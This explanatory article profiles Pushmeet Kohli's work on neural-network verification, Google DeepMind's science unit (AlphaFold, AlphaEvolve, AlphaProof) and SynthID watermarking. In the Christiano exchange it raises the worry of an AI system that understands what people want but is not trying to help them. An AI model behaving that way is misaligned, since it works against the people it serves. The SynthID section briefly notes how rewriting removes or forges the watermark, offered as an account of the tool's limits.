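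Dvijotham and colleagues allowed their method 300 seconds for each pairing of an image with a wrong label. For networks with smooth activation functions, which earlier methods handled badly, the upper limit they proved on the error rate nearly matched the error rate an attack achieved, but only for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. They also obtained what they believed were the first useful guarantees on CIFAR-10, for a model they admitted was rather poor. The method was flexible enough to use beyond image classification, and in another test it proved a limit on how often a forecast about a GitHub software project could flip if someone altered the input data by up to 3 per cent.

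### Verification in 2026

Researchers still cannot verify networks of every kind and size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call the field an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in their competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The tools had to work on this network but could not necessarily prove every claim about it. Some of the questions about it allow changes to only a single pixel.

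How hard a network is to verify depends as much on the kind of question being asked as on the network's size. One set of networks has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so there are far fewer input combinations to cover than with an image. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are particularly hard to verify. The competition's two small transformers for classifying photographs have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the people who proposed them cut them down to make verification feasible. They label about 60 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has a precise specification for most of what they do.

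The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with splitting. Splitting would also have let the interval method prove the claim in the example. If $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.5, then $h_1$ is at most 0.3 and $h_2$ is at least 0.5. If $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, then $h_1$ is at most 0.4 and $h_2$ is at least 0.6. In both cases $h_2$ exceeds $h_1$ by at least 0.2, which proves the claim. But a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

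In 2019, Kohli and his co-authors hoped that AI would help verification keep up with AI. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, is a step in that direction because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Kohli's views and Christiano's reply

Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that he saw safety work as making ambitious systems possible, not as holding back progress. Someone driving one kilometre will probably arrive safely without a seatbelt, he said, but among people driving around the planet, those who finish will be the ones who wore one. He thought everyone in machine learning should ask whether their systems are robust. When Wiblin asked whether it might be better to delay some work on making AI more powerful, Kohli said it depended on the context.

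He expected specifications to be a bigger obstacle than proofs, because "you can only verify what you can specify". A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but a car is hard to define, since a child's scooter may also have four wheels. He was hopeful about the proofs. Although no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, engineers have built tools that do this for many useful programs.

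Kohli also thought that near-term and long-term safety problems were fundamentally similar, since both concern whether a system does what people want. The main difference he saw was in the language needed to write specifications. A specification for a narrow system can use a limited vocabulary, but an AGI could take on any task, and it is unclear what language could describe everything people want from it.

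A few weeks later, Wiblin summarized these views for Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI who had skimmed the transcript, and asked for his response. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano agreed that making AI do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable, and thought a good solution more likely than not. He was enthusiastic about adversarial testing, adversarial training and verification, because ordinary training cannot rule out a catastrophic failure in a situation it never covered. He saw verification as one way to address the situations an adversary would also miss. Uesato's earlier paper on weak attacks acknowledges him for early discussions of its ideas.

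Christiano disagreed about which work matters most for the long term. Some work mainly changes when AI reaches a given level of capability, while other work changes the course AI takes. If all AI research speeds up equally, the dangers and the solutions both arrive sooner, and the odds of a good outcome stay roughly the same. Christiano therefore advised people who care about the long term to favour problems that companies don't need to solve to make their products useful. Kohli's seatbelt comparison doesn't address this argument, because it fits failures that developers already have good reason to fix, since those failures would stop them from reaching their own goals.

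Christiano accepted that it is hard to communicate goals to a machine, but expected commercial pressure to push developers to work on it, because a system that misunderstands its users is not much use. He worried more about a system that understands what people want but isn't trying to help them get it. Kohli could reply that such a system breaks its specification, which would make this the same problem he was already working on. But Christiano has the stronger case here, because by Kohli's own rule, nobody could verify that a system is trying to help without first specifying what that means, and bounds on pixel changes are far from such a specification.

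Christiano also guessed that he was less optimistic than Kohli. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value at "tens of percent", while Kohli had given no figure. Kohli didn't give TIME a figure in 2023 either, but described himself as "cautiously optimistic or optimistically cautious" and said he thought AI would ultimately solve more problems than it creates.

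## Leading the science unit at Google DeepMind

Kohli took charge of DeepMind's science programme within about two years of arriving, while he was still building the safety team. The unit that grew out of it works on proteins, genomes, materials, fusion, weather and mathematics. Kohli was mostly a senior manager and adviser on the unit's best-known systems, and other people led the research.

### From the science programme to Google Cloud

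In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) recalls that Hassabis encouraged him to set up and lead the programme, but he gives no date. In a May 2026 interview (Lubroth, 2026, *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*), he spoke of the unit's work over "the last eight to nine years", which would put its start in 2017 or 2018, soon after he joined. By December 2023, when MIT Technology Review quoted him, he was vice president of research.

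Kohli's role at Google Cloud is newer. SXSW London's speaker page still called him "VP, AI for Science" in April 2026. About a year after AlphaEvolve's launch in May 2025, he signed as Chief Scientist of Google Cloud in a post written with Vahdat, *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*. He may have been appointed somewhat earlier, since conferences don't always use a speaker's latest title.

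In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over. The memos Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*) list Gemini, frontier AI research and the app and developer teams as Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities, but do not mention Kohli or identify who oversees the science unit. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes Hassabis's new job as partly about scientific uses of AI, but does not mention the unit. Google Research listed both of Kohli's posts in July. He probably still holds them, though neither the memos nor the news reports confirm it.

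### How the unit picks problems

Kohli told Lubroth that the unit takes on a problem only if it meets four conditions:

1. Researchers in the field agree that solving it would be transformative.
2. They also agree that someone will solve it eventually.
3. They nearly all expect this to take more than five to ten years.
4. The unit believes they are right about the first two points but wrong about the timing, and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the time they expect.

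The unit has started work on roughly two problems a year, 16 to 18 in all. Kohli said it takes them one at a time because defining a problem precisely and deciding how to measure progress on it is a lot of work.

AlphaFold fits these conditions fairly well. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few biologists doubted the value of predicting it. There was also good reason to think the problem had a solution. *Introductory Notes* (2026) recounts that the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that the amino acid sequence alone determines the shape.

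The timing is harder to check because there is no agreed forecast to compare it with. Progress had been slow in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The best scores on the hardest proteins stayed at about 40 out of 100 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind began work in 2016 and succeeded in 2020, which was less than half the expected wait if biologists in 2016 thought it would take another ten years.

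Kohli also described the conditions long after AlphaFold had succeeded, and work on AlphaFold began before he joined. One success can't show that the conditions are a good way to pick problems. Showing that would require a list of everything the unit has tried, including the failures.

The conditions also leave out data, which mattered a great deal. In his essay, Kohli says protein folding suited AI because it had a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data. Simulating a whole cell would probably meet the conditions about importance and difficulty, but Kohli told Lubroth that the data on cells are too noisy and too scarce. A protein measured in Asia is roughly the same as one measured in Europe, but cells can behave quite differently.

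### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, starts by looking up related proteins from other species. Their sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. Suppose that whenever position 12 in the chain changes from a positive to a negative charge, position 80 changes the other way. The two positions probably touch, because a change in only one would break the bond between them.

The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly updates each using the other. It also compares positions in threes, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is 4 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 9 apart. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) A final part of the network turns the tables into 3D coordinates, and the whole process runs several times, with each result feeding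 into the next run. The program also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. Kohli told Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that scientists adopted AlphaFold because it was accurate and also indicated when it was likely to be wrong.

The CASP contest measures the percentage of a predicted protein chain that lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position, then averages the four figures. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reported a typical error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The contest used unpublished structures, so the answers could not have been in AlphaFold's training data,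 which makes the results unusually strong evidence of its accuracy.

Kohli's essay lists how proteins change shape and what they do as questions that remain open after AlphaFold. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. DeepMind has also published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, which Kohli says over three million scientists have used.

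John Jumper led the redesign that produced AlphaFold 2. The 2021 paper's note on contributions credits Jumper and Hassabis with leading the research. It lists Kohli among those who managed the research and those who gave technical advice, but not among the four people who conceived the project. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry likewise recognized Hassabis and Jumper, who shared half of it. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins. Jumper left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also moved there (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

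### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

Kohli was more closely involved in the research on a series of systems that discover algorithms. He is the last author on the 2022 AlphaTensor paper and second to last on the papers about its successors, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Alhussein Fawzi and Matej Balog worked on several of these systems, as did M. Pawan Kumar, who had worked with Kohli at Oxford Brookes.

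AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two numbers costs a computer more than adding them, especially when each "number" is itself a large block of a bigger matrix. The aim is therefore to use as few multiplications as possible. An algorithm for multiplying matrices $a$ and $b$ forms $R$ products and combines them into the answer $c$:

$$m_r=\Big(\sum_{i,j}u^{(r)}_{ij}a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i,j}v^{(r)}_{ij}b_{ij}\Big),\qquad c_{ij}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}w^{(r)}_{ij}m_r.$$

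The task is to find weights $u$, $v$ and $w$ that always give the right answer with the smallest $R$. The school method uses 8 products for 2×2 matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 products instead of 64.

AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game in which each move adds one multiplication and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible. It reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices to 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The best known method for ordinary numbers still needed 49.

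AlphaTensor could only search for one kind of algorithm. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that his colleagues also wanted results people could read. A neural network might schedule jobs in a data centre better than existing code, but engineers can't easily debug the network when something breaks. FunSearch, published in 2023, therefore searched for programs, much as Kohli's program-synthesis work at Microsoft had.

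FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs in a loop. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores the result. The system puts a few of its best programs into a prompt and asks a language model to improve on them. The evaluator scores each new program, and the system saves the good ones for use in later prompts. This can work even if most of the model's suggestions are wrong, because the evaluator filters them out.

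FunSearch's best-known result was on the cap set problem, which is related to the card game Set. Each card has four features with three options each, and players look for three cards that, on every feature, are all alike or all different. Players can lay out at most 20 cards without such a trio. Mathematicians study the same problem with more features. For eight features, the largest known collection without a trio had 496 cards, until FunSearch produced a program that builds one with 512. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, read the program and noticed symmetries in the problem that nobody had recognised.

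In FunSearch, a person had to write a template, and the model filled in one short function. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole programs in several languages and needs far fewer attempts. For the matrix problem, it improved a program that searches numerically for the weights, and that program found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 products. The method also works on blocks, so the saving grows with matrix size. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, applying it five times uses about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, although extra additions can cancel the gain on real hardware.

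AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen with a method that used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones, but in June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need them. AlphaEvolve's 48 was a real advance, but only among methods that can be repeated on larger matrices by treating blocks of a matrix as single entries. Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 multiplications in 1970, but his method relies on $xy$ being equal to $yx$, which holds for numbers but not for blocks.

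DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In their post, Kohli and Vahdat list later uses, including correcting errors in DNA sequencing and designing warehouses, but give no figures. All of these tasks need an evaluator that people can trust. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that when the evaluator is only an approximate simulation, someone still has to test the result in the real world.

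### SynthID

SynthID marks content made by AI so that software can recognise it later. DeepMind launched it for images in 2023 and described the version for text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). Kohli is the last author, and three members of his early safety team, Sven Gowal, Po-Sen Huang and Robert Stanforth, are also on the paper.

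A language model writes one token, usually a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID keeps the probabilities but changes how the token is picked. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, which look random to anyone without the key. The system then draws two candidates and keeps the one assigned a 1, or either one if they tie.

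Suppose the model gives "quick" a probability of 50 per cent, "rapid" 30 and "swift" 20. Two draws give different words 62 per cent of the time, and then at least one of them has a 1 in three cases out of four. When both draws give the same word, it has a 1 half the time. The winner therefore has a 1 with probability

$$0.62\times 0.75+0.38\times 0.5=0.655,$$

compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Each word still comes up as often as before when averaged over all possible keys, so the writing shouldn't get worse. The actual system runs a knockout tournament with 30 rounds, each with its own set of 0s and 1s, which makes the mark stronger.

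A program with the key can detect the mark by working out the 0s and 1s again and counting the 1s, without using the language model. In the one-round example, 200 words would have about 131 ones instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. Twenty words would have about 13 instead of 10, but unmarked text of that length has 13 or more about one time in eight, so short passages are hard to identify. Passages where the next word is nearly certain, such as a quoted poem or a plain fact, are also hard to identify because both draws usually give the same word.

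The researchers tested whether the mark affected quality in the live Gemini chatbot, using nearly 20 million responses, some marked and some not. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the mark, though few people click either button and the trial did not test detection.

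Rewriting or translating the text can remove the mark, and attackers may learn enough about the mark to forge it. SynthID also can't identify text from a model whose developer doesn't use it. Anyone running an open model can switch the marking off, so unmarked text could still come from an AI.

### AlphaProof and Co-Scientist

AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it has the kind of evaluator that Kohli considers essential. It learned by trial and error on millions of problems that another program had translated into Lean. For the hardest questions, it also generates many variants and practises on them before trying the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it matched the score of a silver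 medallist, though it needed days of computation and contestants get nine hours. Thomas Hubert is the first author of the AlphaProof paper and David Silver is the last. A year later, a Gemini model working in ordinary language achieved a gold-medal score within the contestants' time limit.

Co-Scientist, which several Google teams announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses for researchers to test. Some copies of Gemini suggest ideas, and others criticise, rank and rewrite them. Kohli co-wrote the paper describing it with many others. In its best-known test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His group had found the answer but had not published it. These pieces build their own protein shells and attach tails taken from various viruses that infect bacteria, and the tail determines which species they can enter.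 After two days, Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first.

The answer was less new than it sounded. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the group had already shown in a 2023 paper that the pieces take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had been given that paper. Penadés agreed that all the parts of the answer had already been published, but said the system had connected them. The connection was still useful, because his own group had been slow to make it. But comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the laboratory's decade is misleading, because much of that decade went into experiments, which Co-Scientist did not do.

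### Who will choose the problems

Kohli expects the division of labour in this test to become normal. He told Lubroth that science consists of deciding what the problem is and working out how to solve it, and that AI will take over much of the solving. He said people will keep deciding on the problems "for the foreseeable future", because a problem starts with something a human doesn't understand. To choose the best problem for humanity, he said, an AI would need a model of society as a whole, which isn't possible at the moment. This extends his earlier view that specifications would be a bigger obstacle than proofs. He is forecasting from current limits, though, and gives no reason why AI could never choose problems.

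He also expects progress to depend on how fast people can check results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. For example, the unit's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 would be stable, which Kohli describes as about 800 years' worth of progress. But when the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published list in 2024, they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show that anyone can make it or that it would be useful.

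Lubroth also asked about a study in Nature which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive about five times as many citations. Across science, though, AI use was associated with a 5 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. Kohli called this correlation rather than causation. He said that fields with plenty of data and a habit of using computers adopt AI first, and that the others will catch up as they collect data and build ways to measure progress.

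That may explain where AI is used now, but it doesn't address the worry that researchers will move to topics where data already exist. Kohli offered no evidence that the gap is closing, and his account of cell biology suggests that closing it could be slow and expensive. His unit's conditions also favour established topics, because they require a field to agree in advance that a problem matters.
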